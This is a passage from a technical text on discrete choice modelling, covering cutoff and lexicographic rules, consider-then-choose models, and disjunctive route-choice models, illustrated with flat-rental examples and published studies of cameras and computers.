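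The restriction generalises a test by Arndt Bröder, who compared halving weights with equal weights. In one of his experiments, 28 per cent of the 40 participants made choices that fitted halving weights, none made choices that fitted equal weights, and the other 72 per cent could not be classified. Allowing q to be greater than 1 covers people who care more about some attributes than others but still trade them off.

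No theory determines what q should be. Yee and colleagues mainly used q = 4 because it separated compensatory from lexicographic people reasonably well on artificial data. They applied it to 339 students who ranked smartphones, some after first choosing the ones they would consider. The lexicographic model predicted the order of new pairs of phones better than the restricted additive model for 56 per cent of the students and worse for 43 per cent. The additive model's predictions improved as q rose, which suggests that a few features carried very large weights for many students. At q = 4, though, the split is too even to justify calling smartphone buyers in general non-compensatory.

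The cap detects dominant attributes, and cutoff rules don't always have them. The conjunctive rule over all attributes needs only equal weights and a high minimum score, so it satisfies even the strictest cap. The cap begins to matter when a person ignores some attributes. Suppose that someone counts passes on s of m yes-or-no attributes and ignores the rest. Under the cap, an ignored attribute must still have at least 1/q of the weight of a used one. The score gives the right answers only if one used attribute outweighs all m − s ignored ones together, which requires

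q > m − s.

With seven attributes and q = 4, the restricted model can therefore reproduce the accept-or-reject decisions of anyone who uses four or more attributes, however many passes that person requires. It fails for someone who uses three or fewer. If the restricted model fits such decisions well, the analyst can rule out heavy reliance on a few attributes, but the person may still be using cutoffs.

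### Rules that no weights can reproduce

An additive score can still represent some disjunctions of conjunctions, such as the rule of the tenant with a veto on rent, if rent counts double. It cannot represent others, such as the rule of a tenant who accepts either a good rent with a good commute or a good size with a balcony.

Call the four conditions a, b, c and d, let the w's be their weights, and let T be the minimum score. Consider four flats that each meet exactly two conditions. The tenant accepts the one with a and b and the one with c and d, and rejects the one with a and c and the one with b and d. The weights would have to satisfy

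- w(a) + w(b) ≥ T
- w(c) + w(d) ≥ T
- w(a) + w(c) < T
- w(b) + w(d) < T.

Adding the first two shows that the four weights total at least 2T, but adding the last two shows that they total less than 2T, so no weights can work. Giving points to the failed conditions as well would not help. Each condition is met once and missed once across the two accepted flats, and also across the two rejected flats, so the two totals would still be equal.

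An additive score can still come close to the tenant's rule. With weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a minimum of 4, it agrees with the tenant on 15 of the 16 combinations of the four conditions. It wrongly rejects only the flat that has a good size and a balcony but meets neither of the other conditions. If the data contain few such flats, the additive model will appear to fit almost perfectly, so an analyst who suspects this kind of rule has to include them on purpose.

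Adding 2 points whenever size and balcony are both good corrects the last error, so the error came from requiring the utility to be additive. Any rule that always gives the same answer for the same alternative can be represented by a utility, such as one that assigns 1 to acceptable alternatives and 0 to the rest.

### Fixed cutoffs as a ranking

The same holds when the person goes on to choose. Suppose the tenant rules out rents above 1000 euros and then picks the flat with the highest V among the rest. This amounts to ranking all flats, with those that pass the rent test above those that fail, and V deciding within each group. The order is P, R, Q, S. A single utility function gives the same order:

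U = V if the rent is at most 1000 euros, and U = V − 1000 if it is higher.

If a tenant would rather rent nothing than break the limit, renting nothing also needs a utility, say −500, which is below that of any ordinary flat that passes and above that of any that fails. The tenant then maximises a utility in the economist's sense, because one fixed ranking determines the choice from any list of flats.

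But the utility drops by 1000 points as soon as rent exceeds 1000 euros. Between 700 and 1000 euros, the tenant will still pay 5 euros more in rent for each minute cut from the commute. At 1001 euros, the commute would have to be 20,000 minutes shorter to make up for the drop. The marginal rate of substitution is therefore undefined at 1000 euros.

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) generalise this result in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*. They study people who choose by *checklist*. These people go through a list of properties as in elimination by aspects, but in a fixed order, and skip any property that all the remaining alternatives lack. The paper proves that anyone with a fixed checklist chooses as if maximising a utility. The utility gives an alternative 1/3 for having the first property, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third, and so on. Each term is larger than the sum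 of all later terms, so the first property on which two alternatives differ determines which has the higher utility.

If the tenant checks rent, then commute, then size, P scores 13/27, R 9/27, Q 4/27 and S 0. To represent a buyer who refuses to go below a standard, Mandler and colleagues add walking away as an alternative that satisfies every property. They then add a final check that repeats the last property, except that walking away no longer satisfies it. The buyer therefore chooses a car that satisfies every property if there is one and otherwise walks away, which is the conjunctive rule.

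The converse nearly holds. If someone maximises a utility and chooses from finite sets, their choices can also be described by a checklist, which can be short. Three properties are enough to tell eight levels of utility apart: being in the top four levels, being in levels 8, 7, 4 or 3, and being in an even-numbered level. Twenty properties can separate more than a million levels. In the version published in 2012, Mandler and colleagues call choosing by checklist and maximising utility "nearly equivalent".

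We can infer little about effort from the equivalence, because a property can be any set of alternatives. A checklist can include "has one of the four highest levels of utility", but a tenant would have to weigh rent against commuting to check it. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) extends the approach to website filters, where people can use only the properties the site has chosen.

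The result also distinguishes cutoffs from a strict lexicographic rule. If rent and commuting time can take any value, no numerical utility can represent the preferences of someone who follows a lexicographic rule, and therefore no checklist of this kind can either. A person with a few cutoffs is closer to the textbook consumer, because a utility can represent their choices.

### When the standard depends on the menu

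All of this assumes that the properties stay the same from one set of alternatives to the next. Mandler and colleagues exclude, for example, a shopper who looks first at the cameras on the top shelf, because two shops can stock the same cameras on different shelves. Being "best in the set" can also change from one set to the next, since it depends on the other alternatives.

Cazor and colleagues apply this standard to the fast trip, the cheap trip and the compromise described earlier. Their traveller accepts any trip that is best on time or cost. If more than one trip is accepted, the traveller chooses the one with the lowest sum of time and cost, and picks at random if the sums are equal. The resulting choice probabilities depend on which trips are available.

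| Trips on offer | Fast | Cheap | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast and cheap | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Fast and compromise | 0 | – | 1 |
| Cheap and compromise | – | 0 | 1 |

When only the fast trip and the compromise are available, each is best on one attribute, and the compromise is chosen because its sum is lower, 2.4 against 3. When the cheap trip is added, the compromise is no longer best on any attribute. The probability of choosing the fast trip then rises from 0 to 0.5, which violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce these choices.

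Cazor and colleagues also fitted a logit to 3000 invented choices by people like this, 1000 in each of three situations, in which nobody ever takes the compromise. The estimated weights were +2.66 for time and +3.02 for cost, which would mean that people prefer longer and more expensive journeys. The table compares the invented choices with the shares that these weights imply.

| Situation | Fast (time, cost) | Cheap | Compromise | Choices (%) | Logit (%) |
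|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 54 / 38 / 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.4, 3.4 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 46 / 32 / 22 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2.6, 2.6 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 32 / 22 / 46 |

In the first two situations, the compromise has the lowest total of time and cost. Negative weights of similar size would give it the highest utility, so the logit can fit the fact that nobody chooses it only with positive weights, which make time and cost desirable. In the third situation, the compromise has the highest total, so the same positive weights give it the highest utility. The logit's log-likelihood is −3012, compared with −3296 for random guessing and −2059 for the better of two disjunctive models. With the first situation alone, the weights could not be estimated, because the fit keeps improving as both grow.

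The wrong signs suggest a problem with the simple logit, but they don't rule out utility maximisation. If some travellers care only about time and others only about cost, the first group takes the fast trip, the second takes the cheap one, and nobody takes the compromise. A logit with two classes of taste would fit these 3000 choices with sensible signs. The two explanations predict different choices if the cheap trip is removed. The travellers who care only about time would still take the fast trip, while Cazor and colleagues' traveller would switch to the compromise. An analyst who sees only choices from the full set of routes cannot observe this difference.

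### Apartments and negatively correlated attributes

Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, used choices between apartments to test how much error results from fitting a compensatory model to people who decide in a non-compensatory way. They first worked out which errors to expect. They then varied the number of apartments on offer and studied the choices with both a logit and *verbal protocols*, records of what people say while they decide.

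The attributes people used and the weights in the logit changed with the number of apartments, as Johnson and Meyer had predicted. They had also expected the logit to predict less accurately as people's decision process changed, but the results did not support this, evidently because the weights adjusted to whatever people were doing. This supports using the logit to forecast choices from sets like those in the data. It gives less support for applying weights estimated from sets of three apartments to a website with two hundred, or for interpreting the weights as how much people would pay for a shorter commute.

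A later simulation by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose (1989) was less favourable to the additive model. Cazor and colleagues report that random utility models could not approximate every non-compensatory rule in the simulation, and that they failed most notably when attributes were negatively correlated, so that alternatives good on one attribute tended to be bad on another.

A small example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose a tenant rates flats from 0 to 10 on price and location and requires at least 4 on both. If the ratings are (9, 8), (6, 5) and (3, 2), the first flat passes and also has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If they are (9, 2), (6, 4) and (2, 9), only the middle flat passes, but no weights make it the best. With weight w on price and 1 − w on location, it beats the first flat only if w is below 0.4 and the third only if w is above 0.56. The choice of rule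 therefore matters when good levels on one attribute come with bad levels on another. When good levels go together, different rules pick the same alternative, as in Kohli and Jedidi's tumour data, on which the two models did equally well.

In this example, an additive model can still rank the middle flat first if the part-worth of each rating drops steeply below 4. Analysts can find that drop if they estimate a separate part-worth for every level and have data on enough flats on both sides of it, but not if they assume that part-worths follow a straight line.

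People may rely less on cutoffs when attributes are negatively correlated, which is where an additive model can't imitate them. *Correlation conflict and choice* (1993) predicts that the more negatively correlated the attributes are, the more people will use strategies that process most of the information and make trade-offs. This would make the problem that Johnson, Meyer and Ghose found less serious, since their simulation assumed that people keep to a non-compensatory rule. But people would have to notice the conflict and be willing to do the extra work, and in a long list of flats they may have screened out most of the difficult cases before any trade-off comes up.

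## Screening first and maximising utility afterwards

If people rule out most of a long list before weighing trade-offs, a model of the whole decision needs two stages. In a *two-stage model*, a screening rule narrows the options to a consideration set, and a second rule, usually utility maximisation, selects from it. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that knowing the consideration set removes 80 per cent of the uncertainty about what a person will choose. But choice data record only the final choice, so the analyst has to infer the screening stage.

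### Adding up over possible consideration sets

The economist Charles Manski set out the general form in 1977. The probability that a person chooses alternative i is

Pr(i) = Σ Pr(C) × Pr(i | C),

where the sum runs over every set C that the person might have considered. Pr(C) is the probability that the person considered exactly that set, and Pr(i | C) is the probability of choosing i from it.

Suppose all tenants have the logit utility used earlier, but half of them also refuse any rent above 1000 euros. Those tenants choose between P and R, and the logit gives P 62 per cent and R 38 per cent. The other half choose among all four flats, and 88.2 per cent of them take Q. Q's overall share is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 88.2, or 44.1 per cent.

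An ordinary logit can match these shares exactly if the analyst gives each flat its own constant, but it mispredicts how the shares respond to changes. If Q's landlord cuts the rent from 1050 to 1000 euros, the ordinary logit predicts that Q's share will rise to 57 per cent. In the two-stage model it rises to 93 per cent, because half of the tenants now consider Q for the first time.

This example has only two possible consideration sets. In general, J alternatives have 2^J − 1 non-empty subsets, which is 63 for six alternatives, more than a million for 20 and more than a trillion for 40. The computer has to calculate a choice probability for each subset and each observed choice, and recalculate them all for each new set of weights tried during estimation.

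Joffre Swait and Moshe Ben-Akiva estimated such a model in 1987, and several marketing researchers followed. Hauser and colleagues call the approach "choice-set explosion". A logit formula gives the probability that a person considers each alternative. The analyst assumes that these judgements are independent, so the probability of a set is the probability of considering each alternative in it, multiplied together with the probability of not considering each of the others. This assumption leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but the analyst must still sum over the same number of sets. Screening in these models is compensatory, because an alternative's strengths raise its probability of being considered and can make up for its weaknesses.

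Leaving out the screening stage can bias a model's estimates. Bell and colleagues cite a study by Chiang, Chib and Narasimhan, which found that ignoring differences between people's consideration sets leads analysts to underestimate the effect of marketing and overestimate the effect of tastes and past purchases.

Cutoffs greatly reduce the number of possible sets. A tenant who accepts a rent of 1050 euros also accepts one of 950. So if tenants screen on rent alone, the only non-empty sets are {R}, {R, P}, {R, P, Q} and the set of all four flats, which makes four sets instead of 15.

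### Giving each person cutoffs and part-worths

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, estimated cutoffs from choices without listing the possible consideration sets. Every attribute is scaled so that more is better, and an acceptability indicator is 1 if the attribute's level exceeds the person's cutoff. The conjunctive and disjunctive screens combine these indicators as described earlier. A third, compensatory screen passes an alternative if its weighted sum V exceeds a minimum. For the four flats, a minimum of −6.2 would pass P and Q.

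The person chooses the alternative with the highest U = V + ε among those that pass the screen. Gilbride and Allenby assume ε follows a normal distribution, which makes this stage a probit model, similar to the logit. Alternatives that fail the screen have a choice probability of exactly zero.

In the model, each person has their own part-worths and cutoffs. Part-worths and price cutoffs follow normal distributions across the population. For an attribute with a few distinct levels, the model estimates the proportion of people whose cutoff falls at each level, including a level so low that every alternative passes. People with that cutoff don't screen on the attribute.

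The estimation relies on *data augmentation*, which treats the unseen utilities as additional unknowns and draws simulated values for them. The computer repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Using the current cutoffs, it works out which alternatives each person would have considered. It then draws a utility for every alternative, making sure that the chosen one has the highest utility in the set.
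2. It updates the person's part-worths to fit those utilities, as in an ordinary regression.
3. It draws new cutoffs from those consistent with the choice. They must let the chosen alternative through and exclude every alternative with a higher utility.
4. It updates the population's distributions of part-worths and cutoffs.

Suppose a tenant chose P, and in one round the simulated utilities equal the V values given earlier. Q then has a higher utility than P, so the new cutoffs must exclude Q and keep P. Q has a shorter commute and more space than P, so no cutoff on commute or space can exclude Q without also excluding P. The rent cutoff must therefore lie between 950 and 1050 euros. In another round, Q's simulated utility may be lower than P's, and any cutoffs that admit P are allowed. The proportion of rounds in which a cutoff appears measures how probable it is. Each round needs only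 one consideration set per choice, so the method can handle many alternatives.

### The camera study

Gilbride and Allenby applied the model to an experiment in which 302 people each chose one camera or none from each of 14 sets of six. The cameras differed in price, body style, zoom lens, viewfinder and several features, such as the ability to change the film mid-roll. Gilbride and Allenby estimated that 92 per cent of the participants screened on at least one attribute. According to Bell and colleagues, the conjunctive screen fitted the choices better than the disjunctive one.

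Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, re-estimated the conjunctive model on the same data (CBC is choice-based conjoint, the type of experiment just described). They compared it with a model without screening and with an extended version in which people can also have upper limits and, for example, reject a camera for being too cheap. They fitted each model to 12 of each person's choices and used it to predict the other two.

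| Model | Log-likelihood | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Average probability given to the option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | −3460 | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Lower limits only | −2994 | 45.6% | 42.2% |
| Lower and upper limits | −2780 | 45.2% | 42.3% |

Screening improves the fit greatly but the predictions only slightly. Adding lower limits gives about eight more correct predictions out of 604 held-out choices. One reason may be that the models are very flexible. They have 18 part-worths and 11 cutoffs for each person, who made only 12 choices, and the extended version adds 11 upper limits. Wamhoff and Baumgartner could not compute a log-likelihood for the held-out choices, because some people may choose a camera that the model treats as ruled out. The model gives such a choice a probability of zero, which makes the likelihood of the whole data set zero.

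With lower limits only, 42 per cent of the participants screened on price, 25 per cent on body style, 13 per cent on settings feedback and 12 per cent on the zoom lens. No other attribute reached 2 per cent. About 46 per cent screened on one attribute and 26 per cent on more than one. The total of 72 per cent is lower than the 92 per cent that Gilbride and Allenby reported, and Wamhoff and Baumgartner do not comment on the difference. Both figures come from a conjunctive model and the same choices, so neither precisely measures how many people screen.

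With upper limits allowed, the estimates suggest that 67 per cent of the participants rejected cameras for being too cheap, presumably because they took a low price to mean poor quality. About 25 per cent had both a minimum and a maximum price. The published figures on upper limits are not fully consistent, since the proportions for the individual attributes add up to 0.83 limits per person, while the counts imply 1.3. In two smaller experiments with students, on smartphones and printers, at most 5 per cent of participants had any upper limit.

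The estimated trade-offs change with the screening stage. Without screening, people prefer cheaper cameras, with an average weight of 0.69 on minus the logarithm of price. When the model includes lower limits, which for this attribute act as a price ceiling, the weight falls to −0.14, so among the cameras under the ceiling, more expensive ones are slightly more attractive. When the model also has upper limits, the weight rises to 0.39. The three models would therefore give very different estimates of what participants would pay for a zoom lens, and the negative weight would give no sensible estimate. The held-out predictions of the two screening models are too similar to settle which weight is right. A model without screening might also capture a preference for mid-priced cameras if it had a separate part-worth for each price level.

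### When screening on an attribute pays

Cutoffs estimated from choices don't explain why people screen on price and not on a camera's viewfinder. Gilbride and Allenby addressed this question in *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (2006; EBA stands for elimination by aspects). Under their *economic screening rule*, people have an economic reason to screen on a particular attribute. They remove alternatives with certain levels of that attribute, then choose from the rest using a compensatory function of all the attributes.

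Bell and colleagues, whose model resembles this one, give a formula that makes the reasoning concrete. The value of a screening rule is

λ × (number of alternatives removed) − (expected utility lost by removing them),

where λ is the cost of thinking about one more alternative. The expected utility of choosing from a set is the logarithm of the sum of exp(V) over its members. For all four flats this is −3.37. A rule that removes flats with a commute of over 30 minutes leaves P and Q, whose expected utility is −3.42, so the tenant loses 0.05, or the equivalent of 5 euros of monthly rent. A rule that removes flats above 1000 euros leaves P and R, with an expected utility of −5.53, and costs the equivalent of 215 euros a month. Both rules remove two flats, so however much this tenant dislikes thinking, screening on the commute is better. It pays to screen on an attribute whose bad levels go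 with a low total utility.

In a commercial study, which Hauser and colleagues say was about documentaries, the economic rule outperformed elimination by aspects and standard choice models. It did about as well as an equivalent conjunctive model, so the study doesn't show whether people have fixed standards or screen when the benefit outweighs the effort. The difference would matter if the range of products changed, because under the economic rule people can screen on different attributes in a new market.

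### Acceptance probabilities in both stages

In Gilbride and Allenby's model, a camera's price can affect the choice twice, first when it is compared with a cutoff and then as part of the camera's utility. Jedidi and Kohli proposed a simpler model, in which the probability that each attribute level is acceptable determines both what people consider and what they choose.

Let π be the probability that a person accepts an alternative as a whole, calculated from the level probabilities and t with the recursion for the subset-conjunctive rule. The probability of considering a particular set is the product of π for the alternatives in it and 1 − π for those left out. Choice within the set follows a logit with V = β × ln π, so an alternative's choice probability is proportional to π to the power β. Jedidi and Kohli then multiply each set's probability by the alternative's choice probability within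 it and sum over all the sets, as in Manski's formula.

Take two flats with acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and let β be 2. There are four cases:

- The tenant accepts only the better flat, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- The tenant accepts only the other flat, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- The tenant accepts both, with probability 0.54, and then takes the better one with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36) = 0.69.
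- The tenant accepts neither, with probability 0.04.

The tenant chooses the better flat with probability 0.36 + 0.54 × 0.69 = 0.73 and the other with probability 0.23. If β were zero, the tenant would choose at random between two acceptable flats. The larger β is, the more likely the tenant is to choose the flat with the higher acceptance probability.

This specification did better than others that Jedidi and Kohli tried. Making V proportional to π gave a much worse fit. Giving the final choice its own part-worths added more parameters than the improvement in fit justified. But without separate part-worths, the model predicts that two alternatives a person is certain to accept will be chosen equally often, however much better one of them is.

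The model works only if people can choose nothing. Suppose two flats have the same acceptance probability and every tenant has to take one. Each flat gets half of the choices whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so the probability can't be estimated from the choices. If tenants may decline both, 81 per cent do so when the probability is 0.1 and 1 per cent when it is 0.9. Jedidi and Kohli assume that a person who chooses nothing has rejected every alternative during screening. Gilbride and Allenby also allow for someone who finds several cameras acceptable but would rather keep the money.

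### The personal computer study

Jedidi and Kohli applied the model to the computer experiment described earlier, which had 297 participants. The best version had two segments, both with t = 4.

| Acceptance probability, t = 4 | Segment 1 (34% of participants) | Segment 2 (66%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brand: A / B / C / D / E | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.91 / 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.30 |
| Performance: below average / average / above | 0.00 / 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.44 / 0.80 / 1.00 |
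| Warranty: 90 days / 1 year / 5 years | 0.20 / 0.59 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Service: by post / local dealer / on site | 0.24 / 0.79 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Price: low / medium-low / medium-high / high | 0.60 / 0.44 / 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.88 / 0.70 / 0.62 |
| β | 2.85 | 8.29 |

A computer is acceptable if it fails on no more than one of its five attributes. In Segment 1, a high price always fails, so the other four attributes must all pass. A high-priced Brand A computer with above-average performance, a five-year warranty and on-site service is therefore accepted with probability 1 × 1 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. At a low price, the same computer is rejected only if both price and warranty fail, so its acceptance probability rises to 1 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.92.

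The subset-conjunctive model had a log-likelihood of −2157, against −2197 for the Dogit model, and the Bayesian information criterion also favoured it. The two models had almost the same error on held-out choices, but their forecasts differed much more. Jedidi and Kohli imagine a market in which Brand A, at a high price, competes with two other well-equipped brands at a medium-low price. Brand A's choice probability is 0.36 in the subset-conjunctive model and 0.16 in the Dogit model.

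Part of the gap comes from people who buy nothing. The Dogit model gives each segment a fixed probability of considering no alternative. In its first segment this is 0.29, even when all three computers are excellent. In Jedidi and Kohli's model the probability depends on the alternatives offered, and here it falls to 0.01. Brand A's share among buyers also differs, at 36 per cent in one model and 23 per cent in the other.

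The published estimates reproduce the figures of 0.36 and 0.16 only for the smaller segment, and only if Brand A's rivals are C and E, although the article names them as B and E. The same is true of the earlier figures of 0.14 and 0.28 for the effect of cutting Brand A's price. For the larger segment, the same calculation gives about 0.15 in Jedidi and Kohli's model and 0.19 in the Dogit model at the high price, and the price cut adds about 0.28 and 0.32 respectively. The two models therefore differ mainly in their predictions for the smaller segment, which contains a third of the participants.

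### Limits that people can cross

People do not always respect the limits they state. Hauser and colleagues report that survey methods that asked respondents to name unacceptable attribute levels had mixed success, because respondents later chose products with those levels. Such choices are impossible in a model with strict cutoffs.

Joffre Swait's 2001 model has *soft cutoffs*, which lower the utility of an alternative that crosses a limit but don't exclude it. Swait asked people for their limits and applied the model to rental cars. In the simplest case,

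U = V − w × (amount by which the attribute exceeds the limit) + ε.

If the tenant's rent limit is 1000 euros and w is 0.02 per euro, Q exceeds the limit by 50 euros and its utility falls from −3.5 to −4.5, which is still the highest. Below the limit, a minute less commuting is worth 5 euros of rent to this tenant. Above it, each extra euro lowers utility by 0.03 instead of 0.01, so the same minute is worth only 1.67 euros. P overtakes Q if w is above 0.05, and the cutoff becomes strict as w approaches infinity.

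Hauser and colleagues report that Swait claimed an "extremely powerful" improvement in fit over choice-set explosion. Swait's model avoids the sum over choice sets and doesn't assume that people screen before they make trade-offs. But it needs survey data as well as choice data, and its utility is additive with a kink at the limit, so a person with soft cutoffs still makes trade-offs, but at a worse rate beyond the limit.

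Transport researchers later developed *semi-compensatory* models with smooth limits. Francisco Martínez and colleagues proposed one in 2009, the constrained multinomial logit, in which an alternative's choice probability is proportional to φ × exp(V). The factor φ is close to 1 well inside the limit, one half at the limit, and close to 0 well beyond it. One can read φ as the probability of considering the alternative, but the formula gives different choice probabilities from the two-stage model. The table compares the two models for a rent limit of 1000 euros, where φ is 0.993 for P, 0.007 for Q, practically 1 for R and practically 0 for S.

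| Model | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without a limit | 7.2% | 88.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Constrained logit | 59.1% | 4.8% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| Two-stage model with the same φ | 61.5% | 0.6% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Strict limit | 62.2% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |

In a two-stage model, nobody can choose a flat more often than they consider it, so Q's share cannot exceed 0.7 per cent. In the constrained logit, Q's high utility offsets part of the penalty, and its share is about seven times as large. The difference shrinks as the limit becomes sharper.

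### What choices reveal about the screening stage

Some screening hardly changes choices. If all tenants used the disjunctive rule with the usual cutoffs, they would drop only S, and the logit share of Q would rise from 88.2 to 88.3 per cent. An analyst would need a very large sample to detect that difference. Analysts can therefore detect a screen from choice data only if it sometimes removes alternatives that people would otherwise have chosen. The finding that few people use disjunctive screens may partly reflect how hard these screens are to detect.

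A conjunctive screen has a clearer effect on purchases, but a strong dislike can have the same effect. If a household never buys a brand of frozen pizza, it may have ruled the brand out or may prefer others. Kim, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Conjunctive screening in models of multiple discreteness*, study purchases of several products at once. They warn that if people don't buy a product because they find an attribute unacceptable, a model without screening produces preference estimates that are too extreme, because it can explain the missing purchases only by a very low utility. In their data on frozen pizza, they find that conjunctive screening accounts for many of the products that households did not buy.

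Experimenters can make the two explanations easier to separate through their choice of options. To find out whether a tenant has a strict rent limit, they would offer flats just above it that are better and better in every other way. A tenant who merely dislikes high rents will eventually accept one. Standard designs are based on the assumption that people consider every option, so they don't deliberately include such flats. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* develops a method of constructing choice sets for people who screen options with conjunctive or disjunctive rules and then make a compensatory choice.

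Outside experiments, analysts have to rely on variation in the market. In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl proved that choices alone can sometimes identify consideration probabilities, because limited consideration makes people respond asymmetrically to changes in different alternatives. Suppose that tenants always consider flat A and consider flat B with probability 0.8, which falls by 0.002 for each extra euro of B's rent. Tenants who consider both flats choose each one half the time, so B's share is 40 per cent. If the weight on rent is 0.01, an extra euro on A's rent moves 0.2 per cent of all tenants to B. An extra euro on B's rent moves 0.2 per cent to A for the same reason, and another 0.1 per cent because fewer tenants consider B. If everyone considered both flats, the two responses would be equal. Dividing the difference of 0.1 percentage points by B's share of 40 per cent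 gives the proportional fall in the probability of considering B, 0.25 per cent per euro.

The proof requires utility to be linear in rent, and a cutoff rule is one reason to doubt that. Suppose all tenants consider both flats, but an extra euro lowers utility one and a half times as much at B's rent as at A's. The two responses then have the same 3 to 2 ratio without any screening. The method can distinguish screening from smooth trade-offs, but not from an additive utility that drops steeply at a limit.

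Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, also in 2021, assumed much less about how people form consideration sets, specifying only a minimum size. Someone who considered at least three of the four flats and chose P must like P at least as much as two of the others. Inequalities like this give a range of possible tastes instead of a single estimate. In car insurance data, they found that for more than three quarters of households, the model could explain the deductible they chose (the part of a claim that the customer pays) only if they had limited choice sets. This is evidence that people leave options out, but not that they use cutoffs to do so, since a household may never have heard of some options.

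Asking people what they considered removes only part of the uncertainty because, as Bell and colleagues point out, several rules can produce the same consideration set. A tenant who reports considering P and Q may have screened on the commute, on size or on both, or may have required any two of commute, rent and size to be acceptable. A flat with a short commute, a high rent and little space would distinguish screening on the commute alone from the other three rules, but only if such a flat is on the market.

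## Models that mix the disjunctive rule with utility maximisation

In a two-stage model, people use the screening rule only to shorten the list of alternatives, then use utility to choose from those that remain. A disjunctive rule can also produce choice probabilities by itself, so the analyst can assume that some choices follow this rule and others follow a logit. Transport researchers have built such models for route choice, where people may take a road simply because it is the shortest.

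### From "best on something" to choice probabilities

Cazor and colleagues begin with a *deterministic disjunctive model*. A person accepts every alternative that is the best in the set on at least one attribute, and has no preference among the accepted ones. If several alternatives tie for best on an attribute, they share it equally. Let q be an alternative's share of an attribute: 1 if it is the only best one, ½ if it ties with one other, and 0 if it is not the best. Its score over m attributes is

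S = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × … × (1 − qm),

and its choice probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. In the following example, lower levels are better.

| Alternative | A | B | C | Score | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Alternative 1 alone has the best level of attribute A, so its score is 1 whatever its other levels are, and tying for best on B does not raise it. Alternative 4 is within 0.1 of the best level on every attribute, but nobody chooses it.

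Ehrgott, Wang and Watling (2015) softened the rule in their work on how traffic spreads over a network. Their *random disjunctive model* adds a random term to each attribute of each alternative instead of one to its total, so that people can be mistaken, or the analyst uncertain, about which alternative is best on what. With Gumbel terms, the probability that alternative i seems best on an attribute takes the logit form

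q(i) = exp(−s × x(i)) / Σ exp(−s × x(j)),

where x is the attribute's level, the sum runs over all alternatives j, and s is larger the smaller the random terms are. The rest of the calculation stays the same. For the four alternatives, with the same s for every attribute, the choice probabilities are as follows.

| s | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 | Alternative 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
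| Infinite (deterministic) | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 33.2% | 16.6% | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 17.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% |

At s = 2, the compromise is the most popular alternative because it has a good chance of seeming best on each of three attributes. The random model can therefore reproduce some compensatory behaviour.

One of three weaknesses that Cazor and colleagues point out is that the model reacts to attributes that should not matter. Suppose the four alternatives have a fourth attribute, with the same level for all of them. Each alternative then has a one-in-four chance of counting as best on it, and even in the deterministic version the compromise's probability rises from 0 to 8.7 per cent. With ten such attributes, all four alternatives have about the same choice probability. In a logit, an attribute with the same level for every alternative does not affect the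 choice probabilities.

Setting s to zero for an attribute doesn't remove it from the model, because every alternative then has an equal chance of seeming best on it. The analyst therefore has to estimate a separate model for every combination of attributes, or 31 models for five attributes. The model also has no measure of how important an attribute is. If more people take the fastest route than the cheapest, the model can only represent this as people perceiving time more precisely than cost.

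The *generalised random disjunctive model* of Cazor and colleagues adds an exponent d to each attribute:

S = 1 − (1 − q1)^d1 × (1 − q2)^d2 × … × (1 − qm)^dm.

They interpret d as the number of chances an alternative gets to seem best on that attribute. If q is 0.5 and no other attribute counts, the score is 0.5 with d = 1, 0.75 with d = 2 and 0.29 with d = ½. With d = 0 the attribute drops out, so the analyst can handle irrelevant attributes without the 31 models. But the exponents have an effect only when it is uncertain which alternative is best, because if q is 1, the score is 1 for any d above zero.

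The choice probabilities are those of a logit with ln S in place of V, so standard software can estimate the model. Because an alternative's score depends on the levels of its competitors, the model can violate regularity.

The disjunctive model cannot represent people who mostly prefer a compromise. In the earlier example of the fast trip, the cheap trip and the compromise, it keeps the compromise's choice probability below one half. The compromise is always less likely than the fast trip to qualify on time and less likely than the cheap trip to qualify on cost, so its score is smaller than the other two scores added together. A logit has no such limit. Cazor and colleagues derive a ceiling of about 0.63 for the disjunctive model, which is higher than the true one. When they invented 3000 choices of which 2400 went to the compromise, the logit had a log-likelihood of −2162 and the disjunctive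 model −2841.

### The Copenhagen route choices

Since each model fails where the other does well, Cazor and colleagues combine them in a latent class model:

Pr(i) = π × Pr(i | logit) + (1 − π) × Pr(i | disjunctive),

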